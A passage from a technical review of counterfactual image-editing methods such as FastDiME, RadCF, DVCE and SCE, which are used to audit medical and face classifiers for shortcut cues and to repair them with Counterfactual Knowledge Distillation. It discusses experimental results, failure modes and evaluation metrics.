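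### Removing a named cue with FastDiME

Weng and colleagues ran the most extensive of these diffusion experiments on attributes and clinical objects. They suspected a particular cue in each of four datasets and measured how strongly a classifier relied on it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the suspected cue and label pictures according to whether they contain it.
2. Train a separate classifier to recognise the cue. For the medical data, this classifier learned only from pictures of diseased patients, so that it couldn't use signs of the disease as a hint.
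3. Use FastDiME, guided by the cue classifier, to remove the cue from pictures that have it and add it to pictures that don't.
4. Give the original and the edited picture to the classifier under suspicion.
5. Average the change in its confidence.

For $N$ pictures $x_i$ and their edited versions $x_i^c$, the main measure is the mean absolute difference:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f(x_i) - f(x_i^c)\big|$$

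Here $f$ is the suspected classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1.

To check the procedure, Weng and colleagues planted each cue in 100%, 75% or 50% of the training pictures with the target label. The 50% version was balanced so that the cue did not predict the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version and tested all three models on the same balanced pictures. The chest X-rays came from two public collections, CheXpert for pacemakers and NIH for chest drains. The skin pictures came from ISIC 2018, where rulers appear beside some lesions.

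| Cue | Label | Test pictures | MAD, 100% | MAD, 75% | MAD, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | Enlarged heart | 388 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain | Collapsed lung | 1,728 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler marks | Malignant lesion | 508 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Smile | Age | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The effect grows with the planted correlation in all four datasets. Ordinary test scores confirm that the classifiers trained at 100% correlation had learned the cue. Their AUC was 0.98 on test pictures with the same correlation, but between 0.58 and 0.70 on balanced ones.

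The edits have some effect even on the 50% classifiers, the controls for which the cue predicts nothing. At 75%, the MAD is only 0.01 to 0.04 higher than the control's, and the paper gives no error bars for these figures. The absolute difference is a crude measure because it also counts random changes in either direction.

The results for pacemakers are clearer when the direction of the change is kept. Removing a pacemaker lowered confidence that the heart was enlarged by an average of 0.40 at the strongest correlation and 0.14 at 75%, but hardly changed it in the control. Adding a pacemaker raised confidence by 0.26 at the strongest correlation.

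Adding a chest drain raised the strongest classifier's confidence in a collapsed lung by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Incomplete removal may explain the difference. In a separate test of the edits, FastDiME's removals changed the drain classifier's confidence by an average of only 0.22, compared with 0.76 for the pacemaker classifier. If a drain is still partly visible, the diagnostic model's output may change less. A small effect can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the cue or that the edit failed, and the scores for different cues aren't directly comparable.

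The edits can also change more than the cue. In the balanced age classifier, confidence fell by 0.09 when FastDiME removed a smile and by 0.04 when it added one. If the classifier relied only on smiles, the two edits should move confidence in opposite directions, so they must have altered something else that affects apparent age. Weng and colleagues warn that an image generator can reproduce correlations from its training data and so change signs of the disease along with the cue. Their mask limits this for small objects such as pacemakers, but a smile affects much of the face.

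For a named cue, the procedure still has an advantage over comparing accuracy by group. If most patients with pacemakers also have text markers on their X-rays, a drop in accuracy can't show which of the two the model uses, but erasing only the pacemaker can. The procedure also works on new images without diagnoses.

None of this tests an open audit, because the cue classifier guides the edit and the diagnostic model receives the edited image only afterwards. If the diagnostic model relied on the text markers, the pacemaker test would correctly show little effect but would not reveal the real shortcut.

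### Flipping the view of a chest X-ray

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, also name the cue in advance. Their cue is the view of a frontal chest X-ray, which is PA if the beam passes from back to front and AP if it passes from front to back. The view affects the appearance of the entire chest, so a local mask would not help change it.

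Their generator, RadCF, is not a diffusion model. It uses latent flow matching, which also turns noise into pictures but learns a direction of travel instead of a series of denoising steps. Training draws a straight line between a compressed X-ray $z_0$ and random noise $z_1$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1$$

A network learns which way to move at each point between picture and noise, given the picture's view and the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. To flip the view, RadCF follows the path from the picture to noise using the true view, then returns using the other one. The paper tests the quality of diffusion models' edits but doesn't use these models in its shortcut experiments. In one test, a diffusion model flipped the view in 95.7% of pictures and RadCF in 99.6%, so a diffusion version of the shortcut experiments seems feasible.

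Xing and colleagues trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on NIH X-rays with ten levels of planted correlation between effusion and the X-ray view (PA or AP). At the strongest level, 81% of PA X-rays showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of AP X-rays. The level they call unbiased still had a weak link, with effusion in 17.9% of PA and 9.9% of AP X-rays. The levels range from about 0.12 to 0.86 on the correlation coefficient used for other planted cues.

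The classifier's answer changed in 11% of the view-flipped pictures at the weakest level and 47% at the strongest, with a nearly steady rise in between. Mirroring the original pictures, shifting them slightly or altering their colours produced no such rise, so the biased classifiers weren't simply more sensitive to any disturbance. The weakest level is a rough baseline for the edit's side effects, which can be considerable. When RadCF flipped the view in a separate quality test, classifiers used as oracles gave the same answer about effusion in only 72.6% of pictures. Some of that disagreement may come from the oracles, since each view had its own.

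Xing and colleagues then added view-flipped images to the training data and compared this with two standard remedies. The table shows how often the classifier's prediction changed when the view was flipped. The last column gives the AUC on real images at the strongest level.

| Training data | Weakest level | Middle level | Strongest level | AUC, strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.593 | 0.703 |
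| Rare combinations duplicated | 0.214 | 0.307 | 0.468 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary crops, rotations and colour changes | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0.655 | 0.714 |
| View-flipped counterfactuals added | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.712 |

The untreated rate of 0.593 is higher than the 0.47 in the first experiment at the same level, but the two are compatible because the rate varied widely between the five training runs (standard deviation 0.197). The drop to 0.115 is much larger than that variation. Xing and colleagues also used differently adapted versions of RadCF to make the training pictures and to run the audit, so the classifier couldn't pass just by learning patterns specific to one generator.

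Adding counterfactuals clearly made the classifier less sensitive to generated changes of view, but not noticeably better at detecting effusion in real X-rays. At the strongest level, the AUC was 0.712 with counterfactuals and 0.703 without, both well below the 0.841 of the classifier trained at the weakest level. The untreated classifier's 0.703 suggests that view and effusion were much less correlated in the test pictures than in the training data, since a classifier that used only the view would score about 0.96 on pictures with the training bias. Had the test pictures shared that bias, an unchanged AUC could have been a good result, because dropping the shortcut would normally lower accuracy.

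## Why do the counterfactuals miss a planted cue or show a false one?

Every counterfactual image depends on a search, a classifier and an image generator. When an audit misses a planted cue, the likely cause is usually the search, which can stop at a change that affects the classifier but is invisible to people, or fail to reach the cue. When an audit shows a false cue, the change may have come from the generator or from a helper model added to stabilize the search.

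### Adversarial changes that survive denoising

Denoising removes faint noise patterns, but Bender, Herrmann and colleagues point out that a search can still end at a realistic picture whose effect depends on a local quirk of the network. For example, a slightly different skin texture might look natural and change one network's prediction but not another's.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how many adversarial changes end up in the counterfactuals. They used the DVCE method on seven networks, with and without its second classifier, which is hardened against adversarial examples. For each network, they edited 300 ImageNet photographs, each towards a similar class, such as cheetah to leopard. They used other ImageNet classifiers to check whether the edited picture showed the new class. The table gives the results for five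 of the networks, with the range across these other classifiers.

| Audited network | Label flips, with helper | Judges see new class, with helper | Label flips, no helper | Judges see new class, no helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin-L | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
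| Random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

Without the helper, 98% of the edits flipped the prediction of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, but no judge detected the new class in more than about 10% of them. The diffusion model alone therefore allowed many changes that had little effect on other networks. Some of these changes could reflect shortcuts that only AlexNet uses. But the judges were trained on the same photographs and probably learned many of the same shortcuts, so most of the changes are more likely adversarial.

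The robust network did much better because its gradients are less noisy. The helper made no difference to its results because the robust network was itself the helper.

### Why large cues are harder to change

Most methods penalise the total change in pixel values, so editing a large cue adds a large penalty. Suppose a 64 by 64 pixel picture contains an 8 by 8 square. The square covers 64 pixels and the background 4,032, so darkening the background adds 63 times the penalty of darkening the square by the same amount. If the classifier uses the square even slightly, the search may change the square instead of the background. If the classifier ignores the square, the search may fail or find an adversarial change.

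Results for two ordinary face classifiers from Bender, Herrmann and colleagues fit this account. One recognises smiles and the other recognises blond hair, which covers many more pixels than a mouth. The table shows the share of attempts that flipped both the classifier and its distilled copy.

| Method | Smile | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 97% | 41% |
| DiME | 91% | 59% |
| FastDiME | 78% | 39% |
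| Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) | 75% | 89% |

The three older methods do much worse on hair, while SCE does better. Size may not be the only reason, because hair colour also correlates with gender and make-up in these photographs.

### Flat gradients

A search that follows gradients needs the classifier's output to respond to small changes. For a two-class network with raw score $s$ for the original class, the confidence and its slope are

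$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p)$$

The slope of $p$ is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided but only about 0.001 at 99.9% confidence, so the signal for a search based on $p$ is 250 times weaker. DVCE avoids this problem by using the logarithm of the new class's probability, $\log(1-p)$, whose slope is $-p$ and stays near −1 when the classifier is confident.

But the raw score can be flat too. A network trained to separate bright backgrounds from dark ones may give nearly the same score to every clearly bright background. Darkening one a little then has almost no effect on the score, so nothing steers the search toward the further darkening that would flip the label. A classifier that uses a cue confidently could therefore be harder to audit than one that uses it weakly. If few edits flip the label, the audit has failed, and this isn't evidence that the classifier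 is sound.

The problem gets worse when the target class is far from the original. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, note that with many classes, the path to the target can be long and cross regions that belong to other classes. Väth and colleagues found that when they chose less similar targets, such as turning animals into food, the flip rate fell by 23 percentage points for ConvNeXt-L and 35 for Swin-L.

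### Late starts and masks

Augustin and colleagues start DVCE from a partly noised picture to keep the changes small. This late start also preserves large areas of uniform brightness. Averaging the noising formula over a region of $n$ pixels leaves noise with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{n}}$$

At the step where $\alpha_t = 0.5$, this is 0.09 for the square in the earlier example but only 0.01 for the background. The denoiser can therefore recover the background's original brightness almost exactly, and tends to restore it unless the classifier's gradient is strong enough to stop it.

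Consistent with this, Farid and colleagues observed that their method, LDCE, changed coarse features such as shapes in the early denoising steps and fine textures in the later ones. A method that starts late has fewer steps in which it could replace a background.

Masks impose a stricter limit. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case for using them. In its example, an unconstrained edit that turns a jay into a bulbul (another bird) changes the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so an auditor can't tell whether the caption affected the classifier's prediction. The paper's method, RCSB, edits a chosen region and leaves every other pixel unchanged.

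RCSB normally chooses the region to edit from a saliency map. It divides the picture into small cells, adds up the saliency in each, and selects the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the picture, which was 10%, 20% or 30% in the main experiments. The edits flipped the label in at least 94.7% of attempts, but none of those experiments involved a planted cue. A region of that size can't contain the whole background in Square. If the saliency map misses the cue, the edit can't reveal it. An auditor can draw a larger region by hand, but would need a reason to suspect that part of the picture.

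Zeng and colleagues also object that a fixed region can't follow the evidence if the classifier's response shifts during editing. Masks that adapt during the search avoid this, but they still depend on gradients, which may be flat or misleading.

### The generator's own correlations

When an edit changes the cue, the classifier may not have caused the change. Each step combines the classifier's gradient with the denoiser's tendency to make the image resemble the denoiser's training data.

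Suppose the generator learned from Square pictures in which the square and background match 98% of the time. The auditor starts with a bright square on a bright background, and the classifier uses only the background. Its gradient darkens the background. But in the generator's training data, dark squares outnumber bright ones on dark backgrounds by 49 to 1, so the generator tends to darken the square too. With a control classifier that uses only the square, the gradient darkens the square and the generator tends to darken the background. Both audits can end with the same dark-on-dark picture, although the classifiers use different features.

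Bender, Delzer and colleagues describe this failure as swapping the majority groups with each other. An oracle would count both edits as true counterfactuals because the square has changed. An auditor who looked only at the square would miss the biased classifier's shortcut, and one who looked at the background could wrongly conclude that the control uses a shortcut.

The realism condition can therefore hinder the audit, because the clearest evidence of a shortcut is a picture in which only the cue has changed, and such pictures are rare in the skewed data. But the generator doesn't always determine what changes. In the smiling examples that Bender, Delzer and colleagues show, the edits changed the copyright tag before retraining and the facial expression afterwards, so the classifier clearly affected the result.

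A generator trained on other data is unlikely to have learned the planted link. A general text-to-image model's training data probably didn't pair bold copyright tags with smiles, so if the tag changes, the classifier is a more likely cause than the generator. But such a model may be unable to draw the cue, especially in specialised images. Farid and colleagues warn that general models may perform poorly on biomedical images, and that the models' social biases could produce misleading explanations. If a generator associates blond hair with women, an edit towards "blond" could change a man's gender even when the classifier uses only hair.

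Training the generator on balanced data would avoid both problems. Experimenters can do this when they planted the cue, but an auditor looking for an unknown cue doesn't know what to balance.

Other remedies have similar limits. *RadEdit* (2023), a method for testing medical image models, uses masks to specify which regions may change, because spurious correlations might otherwise affect the edits, but the user must know where to put the masks. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) uses no separate generator and derives its realism constraint from the classifier. The paper argues that a separate model can produce explanations that seem plausible to people but don't describe the classifier faithfully.

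*LeapFactual* takes the opposite approach. Cao and colleagues object that most searches stop as soon as they cross the classifier's decision boundary, so an edited digit labelled "6" may not look like a 6. Their method learns what images in each predicted class look like and moves the edit further into the new class. This helps produce convincing examples, but in a shortcut audit, a "6" that doesn't look like a 6 may be the evidence the auditor needs. If colour and shape nearly always match in the data, the method would probably change both.

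### Edits for a network that has learned nothing

Väth and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet with random weights to see what the edits show when the classifier contributes no knowledge. Its gradients carried no information about leopards or any other class, and no edit made it predict the target class. Yet the outside judges found the target class in 14% to 23% of the edited pictures, nearly 20% on average.

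The last column of the table shows that the figure fell to between 0% and 4% without the hardened helper. The helper had therefore supplied the features of the new class. An auditor who looked only at the pictures would have wrongly attributed those features to the network, which had learned nothing.

Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that doesn't flip the audited classifier's label. This would remove all the false evidence for the random network, but it wouldn't solve the problem for trained ones. AlexNet's label flipped in 98% or 99% of attempts with or without the helper, so the filter would discard almost no edits. Yet turning the helper on raised the share of edits in which the judges saw the new class from at most 10% to at least 32%. In many of these edits, a quirk of AlexNet could have caused the flip while the helper caused the visible change.

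In the examples Farid and colleagues show, removing the audited classifier altogether had little effect on DVCE's edits, which is further evidence of the helper's influence. In their tests, DVCE adjusted the helper's gradient whenever it was more than 30 degrees from the audited classifier's. Over 100 pictures and 100 denoising steps, about 97.7% of the gradient pairs were more than 60 degrees apart, so the adjustment applied nearly all the time. This is unsurprising, since two unrelated directions among the nearly 200,000 values in such a picture are almost always close to perpendicular.

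Neither experiment included a planted cue, so the 20% isn't a false-alarm rate for shortcut audits. It does show that a realistic, relevant-looking change is weak evidence about the classifier. A test of false alarms could use a random network alongside the trained control to check the generator and any helper. The trained control is still necessary because random gradients are unlikely to trigger every correlation the generator has learned.

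### How the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer works

SCE keeps ACE's basic approach of repeatedly noising and denoising the picture, but Bender, Herrmann and colleagues changed the search in three ways.

**Smoothing.** Before the search, SCE trains a second network, the surrogate $\hat f$, to reproduce the classifier's answers. The training includes adversarial examples and blends of two pictures, and the surrogate uses smoother activation functions than usual. These choices are meant to remove small bumps in the score while keeping its broad trends. Each step then updates the picture $z$ by

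$$z \leftarrow z - \gamma\, \nabla(\hat f \circ d \circ \dots \circ d)(z + \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise, $d$ is one denoising step and $\gamma$ is the step size. The search follows the surrogate but stops only when the original classifier changes its answer.

SCE restores the unchanged parts of the picture after every step, while ACE restores them only once, at the end. SCE's search therefore continues from a picture that is already mostly restored.

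After the first edit, SCE uses locks to block further changes in the same direction or region. If the first edit darkened the square, the second must make a different change, possibly to the background.

To test these parts, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues removed them one at a time on Square, where the background is the planted cue.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Diversity |
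|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 95.5% |
| No smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| No generative filter | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% | 74.8% |
| No sparsity mechanism | 100.0% | 93.6% | 25.8% | 6.5% |
| No locks | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 7.4% |

Smoothing matters most. Without it, the flip rate drops from 100% to 2%, close to ACE's 3.4% on the same task. This suggests that flat or uneven gradients are the main obstacle in Square, although the test doesn't show which. The generative filter is also necessary. Without it, fewer than half the attempts succeed, and the non-adversarial rate drops from 96.1% to 41.4%.

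The result for the sparsity mechanism (repainting plus a penalty on pixel changes) is harder to explain. Removing it lowers the dominant rate from 103.9% to 25.8%, but if such penalties steer searches towards small features, the background should change more often without them. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues don't discuss this drop. Repainting also enforces the locks between regions, so removing it may have partly disabled them, but the version without locks still has a dominant rate of 90.5%. The penalty on changing many pixels can't be the whole reason that audits miss backgrounds. The flip rate doesn't reveal the drop, since it stays at 100% while the edits mostly stop showing the cue.

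### What SCE does not fix

The locks and repainting work best when features occupy separate places. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, they fail when features overlap, for example because one covers the whole image. SCE's diversity score is 95.5% on Square but 33.6% on Camelyon17, where the colour cast covers the cells. The score is also low, at 30.9%, for the copyright tag, which is far from the mouth, so overlap isn't the only difficulty. Bender and Morik add that SCE rarely produces more than two edits per picture, because each edit locks the regions it changes. SCE could therefore miss some shortcuts in a classifier that has several.

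SCE also does not correct for correlations in its generator. Smoothing changes the classifier's contribution to the edit, but the denoiser can still add whatever usually accompanies the new class. On the ordinary smile classifier, SCE reduced the smile in one image by covering it with heavy make-up, and in another it outlined the face in black without changing the mouth. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues present these as two strategies the classifier uses. They could be, but the experiment had no planted cue and no control to show whether the make-up came from the classifier or the generator.

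The group's later method, DiDAE, edits one direction at a time, so it can handle overlapping features. The October 2026 version also keeps its edits within the range found in the data, so the decoder is less likely to receive something it can't draw. But DiDAE can reveal a cue only if one of its directions captures it, and the automatic names for those directions can mislead. In a classifier for railway cars, the direction named "tracks" represented a central view along a receding track rather than rails in general.

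## Does retraining on the counterfactuals remove the shortcut?

An edit that changes only the planted cue can also be used as a training picture. If making the watermark bolder flips the classifier's answer to "smiling", the correct label is still "not smiling", and the edited picture pairs a bold watermark with an unsmiling face, which is rare in the skewed training data. If the classifier relies less on the watermark after retraining on many such pictures, the edits probably exposed the shortcut.

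Researchers have therefore tested audits by using them to repair classifiers. The repairs often work well, but their success depends only loosely on how often the edits expose the cue. Most of the experiments also didn't include a person who could have learned what the cue was.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

The usual repair procedure is Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* introduced in 2023. It has five steps:

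1. Edit each training picture until the biased classifier, called the student, changes its answer.
2. Show the original and the edit to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the edit is a false counterfactual. Add it to the training data with the original label.
4. If it has, discard the edit.
5. Retrain the student on the enlarged training set, and repeat if necessary.

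According to Delzer and Bender, true counterfactuals are discarded because they tend to fall into groups that are already large, such as smiling faces with bold watermarks. Adding them would preserve the imbalance.

Delzer and Bender made four edits of each of 800 training pictures, or 3,200 in total. Only 16 of the original pictures contradicted the shortcut. If a quarter of the edits changed only the cue, CFKD would add 800 more pictures that contradict the shortcut, making 816, compared with 784 that fit it. Delzer and Bender then retrained only the student's last layer, for a single round.

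The validation pictures contain the same shortcut as the training pictures, so it is hard to tell which version of the student to keep. Bender, Delzer and colleagues use feedback accuracy, the share of edited validation pictures that the teacher accepts as true counterfactuals. This share should rise as the student learns to rely on the right feature.

To compare audits, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues calculate the gain, which is the share of the student's errors that the repair removes:

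$$\text{Gain} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on test pictures without the planted correlation, which equals average group accuracy if the four groups are the same size. A rise from 50% to 75% is a gain of 50%, and so is a rise from 96% to 98%. A negative gain means that retraining lowered the student's accuracy.

### How much the classifiers improve

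In October 2025, Bender, Delzer and colleagues tested CFKD with edits from the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). For the four datasets with a planted or strengthened correlation, they used 1,000 pictures and a correlation of 0.96, which means the shortcut and the label matched in 98% of pictures. The follicle images have only their natural correlation. The table gives average group accuracy in percent.

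| Dataset | No repair | DiffAug | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

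CFKD removed 89% of the errors on Square, 58% on the copyright tag and 52% on Camelyon17. It performed best everywhere except on Camelyon17, where RR-ClArC did better.

Among the rival methods, DiffAug adds random variations of the training pictures, made with a diffusion model. GroupDRO concentrates training on the group with the largest error, and DFR (Deep Feature Reweighting) retrains the last layer on a small set with groups of equal size. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both look for a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC deletes the component along that direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

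Both CFKD and its rivals had privileged help in this comparison. Bender, Delzer and colleagues gave the rivals perfect labels for the cue, and so consider the comparison unfavourable to CFKD. But CFKD's teacher was an oracle trained on data without the planted correlation. It had already learned the task properly, so anyone who had it would have little need to repair the student.

CFKD has a practical advantage when cue and class match in every training picture, because it can create the missing combinations. The methods that need examples from every group can't run on such data. CFKD helped less on Camelyon17 when the student was built on UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 75.2% with UNI's weights frozen, and from 67.9% to 70.6% when they could change.

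### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender both co-authored the October paper, so their April 2026 study is not an independent replication. Its CFKD scores in the five original settings also match the October paper's to the first decimal place, although the DFR scores changed in four of them. The CFKD figures therefore almost certainly come from the same runs.

The study's new evidence on CFKD comes from four datasets in which only one class has a skewed cue. CFKD raised average group accuracy from 68.1% to 91.5% on Square, from 59.4% to 86.6% on the watermark and from 76.2% to 87.2% on blond hair. Accuracy stayed at 75.4% on Camelyon17. CFKD ranked first in six of the nine settings overall and second in two.

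The study also reports accuracy in the worst group, which gives a better idea of how much of the shortcut remains:

| Dataset (98% match in both classes of the training data) | Before | After CFKD | After RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% |
| Watermark | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% |

On Square, CFKD nearly removed the shortcut. In Delzer and Bender's plot of the repaired classifier's predictions, the boundary between the two answers now depends almost entirely on the brightness of the square. On the watermark and Camelyon17, CFKD weakened the shortcut but did not remove it, since the repaired classifiers still get about half of the worst group wrong.

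Delzer and Bender inspected the edits from the failed repair on the one-sided version of Camelyon17. Some mainly changed the colour cast, which was the planted cue, and others changed the cells. They could not work out what had gone wrong. If the edits did show the cue, the audit succeeded even though the repair failed, so a gain of zero from retraining doesn't prove that an audit missed the shortcut.

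The study also offers a rare comparison with heatmap-based repairs. Real datasets seldom come with labels for an unknown cue, so Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the classifier's decisions. They usually had to draw the clusters by hand. The labels were almost perfect on Square, but on the watermark only 20% of the 30 pictures that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there, and RR-ClArC's accuracy with these labels was 57.0% instead of 68.7%. SpRAy produced no usable labels for blond hair. CFKD doesn't need such labels, but in these experiments it had access to the oracle.

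### Oracle, human, mask and random teachers

A teacher in CFKD can be a person or a program. Bender, Delzer and colleagues compared four kinds on Square, with a weaker correlation of 0.6:

- The **oracle** is the classifier trained on unskewed data. CFKD keeps an edit when the oracle disagrees with the student about it.
- The **human** sees the original beside the edit and chooses whether to keep or discard it.
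- The **mask** teacher knows which pixels contain the true feature, and checks whether more of the change falls inside or outside that region.
- The **random** teacher keeps or discards each edit with equal probability.

The oracle teacher improved the student most, but the human and mask teachers also helped. With the random teacher, the student's performance fell to chance. Bender, Delzer and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the extra pictures alone.

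The random teacher is an important control because it shows that retraining on edited pictures does not help with just any labels. The random teacher keeps some edits in which the square changed from dark to bright, and these enter the training data with the wrong label. The student's collapse shows that wrong labels do harm, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from augmentation with correctly labelled pictures.

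DiffAug is a closer test of that, because it uses the same diffusion model as the counterfactuals but doesn't use a teacher or what the student has learned. It made no difference on three of the five datasets and little on Square, but it raised accuracy on the copyright tag from 51.3% to 63.1%, a gain of 24%. Some of CFKD's improvement on the tag could therefore come from ordinary augmentation.

### Which edits repair the classifier best?

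If gain is a good test of an audit, methods that expose the cue more often should produce larger gains. We can check this in the table, which shows the gains that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues reported in June 2025 next to gains calculated from the accuracies that Bender, Delzer and colleagues reported that October.

| Method | Tag, June | Tag, Oct. | Square, June | Square, Oct. | Camelyon17, June | Camelyon17, Oct. |
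|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 37.8% | 57.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 3.0% | 22.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% | −3.8% | −15.4% |
| FastDiME | 8.3% | 18.9% | −3.3% | 75.7% | 16.3% | −10.1% |
| SCE | 69.6% | 58.0% | 93.4% | 88.8% | 22.0% | 52.3% |

SCE has the highest gain in every column, and in October it was the only method that helped on all three datasets. The other methods' results are much less consistent. On the copyright tag, ACE was far behind SCE in June but level with it in October, when the repaired students scored 79.4% and 79.6%. FastDiME made the Square classifier slightly worse in June but raised its accuracy from 51.1% to 88.1% in October.

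Some of this may come from differences between the student classifiers. The June classifiers started from pretrained weights and the October ones from random weights. On Camelyon17, the cue matched the class in every training picture in June and in 98% of them in October. Neither difference obviously favours FastDiME on Square, and the October paper doesn't discuss the change.

Students repaired with DiME and FastDiME reached 62.1% and 60.6% on the tag, slightly less than the 63.1% from DiffAug's random variations. Edits that targeted the student's weaknesses and were checked by an oracle therefore did no better than random ones.

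Two later papers from the group repeated the comparison on Square. Bender and Morik reported a gain of 8.8% for FastDiME in January 2026, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* reported 66.3% in October 2026. Across four papers, FastDiME's gain on this task has been −3.3%, 75.7%, 8.8% and 66.3%, while SCE's has stayed between 88.8% and 93.4%. SCE's lead on Square looks reliable, but we can learn very little from a single gain score for one of the other methods.

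The October 2026 results also separate gain from exposure more clearly than the earlier ones, because they cover four complete runs per method:

| Method | Robust flips on Square | Gain on Square |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.2% | 38.8% |
| DiME | 8.0% | 69.1% |
| FastDiME | 6.9% | 66.3% |
| SCE | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| DiDAE | 81.9% | 77.0% |

DiME robustly flipped only one picture in twelve, but retraining on its edits removed more than two thirds of the student's errors. ACE's standard deviation was as large as its mean, which would fit two runs with no gain and two with a gain of about 78%.

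The most likely explanation is that Square needs very few new examples. If DiME's rate holds over 800 attempts, it produces about 64 robust flips, four times the number of counterexamples in the original training set. That may be enough for a classifier with such a simple task. But an auditor who looks through a dozen edits would find, on average, only one meaningful edit, which would not be enough for an audit.

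A June 2025 experiment on SCE supports the same conclusion. When Bender, Herrmann and colleagues removed SCE's sparsity mechanism, at most a quarter of its successful edits changed the background, the planted cue. The gain fell from 93.4% to 68.7%, much less than exposure did.

### Repair without discovery

The teacher in CFKD never has to identify the shortcut. To label an edited face, the teacher looks at the mouth and decides whether the person is smiling. Even if the teacher never looked at the corner of the picture, the student would still receive faces with bold watermarks labelled "not smiling". The change doesn't even have to be visible. Many of ACE's edited faces are hard to tell from the originals, but "not smiling" is still the correct label for them, and a network can learn from differences that people miss. This may be how ACE matched SCE on the tag.

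*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025), by Hackstein and Bender, counts a shortcut as detected when an edit flips the student's prediction but leaves the teacher's label unchanged. This test is weak because adversarial changes also pass it, and even an edit that does change the cue shows only that the student used something it shouldn't have.

Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the planted cue. Bender, Delzer and colleagues found that CFKD still helped when cue and class were uncorrelated in the training data. They suggest that the oracle passed on knowledge about other, unknown shortcuts. This is welcome if the goal is a better classifier, but it makes gain a confounded measure of whether an audit exposed a particular watermark.

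There are good reasons to use gain as a measure of useful training data, but they don't make it a measure of what a person would understand. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues describe their test as a simulated human study, with an oracle in place of the user. It is reproducible, and it rewards explanations that help fix the model over those that merely match what a user expected to see. The October 2026 paper adds that an edit without meaningful content should teach the student nothing. It also calls gain "coarse and teacher-dependent" and lists a blinded human study as future work.

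DiDAE, the group's faster method, brings the teacher closer to discovering the cue. In January 2026, it raised average group accuracy on Square to 91.9% and on blond hair to 78.3%, slightly below CFKD with SCE. By October, it had larger gains than SCE on blond hair (35.5% against 23.4%) and Camelyon17 (35.0% against 22.2%). However, its Camelyon17 results varied by about 10 points between runs, and SCE had only one run there.

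Because each DiDAE edit follows one direction, the teacher can look at a collage of originals and edits and give the whole direction a single label. To do this, the teacher must judge what the direction changes, not just the class of each picture. On Square, labelling directions worked as well as consulting the oracle about every edit (gains of 80.1% and 79.2%). On blond hair, the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, because each direction mixes several features and one label has to cover them all.

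Knowing the cue's direction isn't enough to remove the shortcut, either. For a linear classifier built on DiDAE's encoder, deleting that direction gave a gain of 53.4% on Square, while retraining on the counterfactuals gave 84.7%. On blond hair, the figures were 22.6% and 70.6%. According to the October paper, the encoder stores the same concept in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others.

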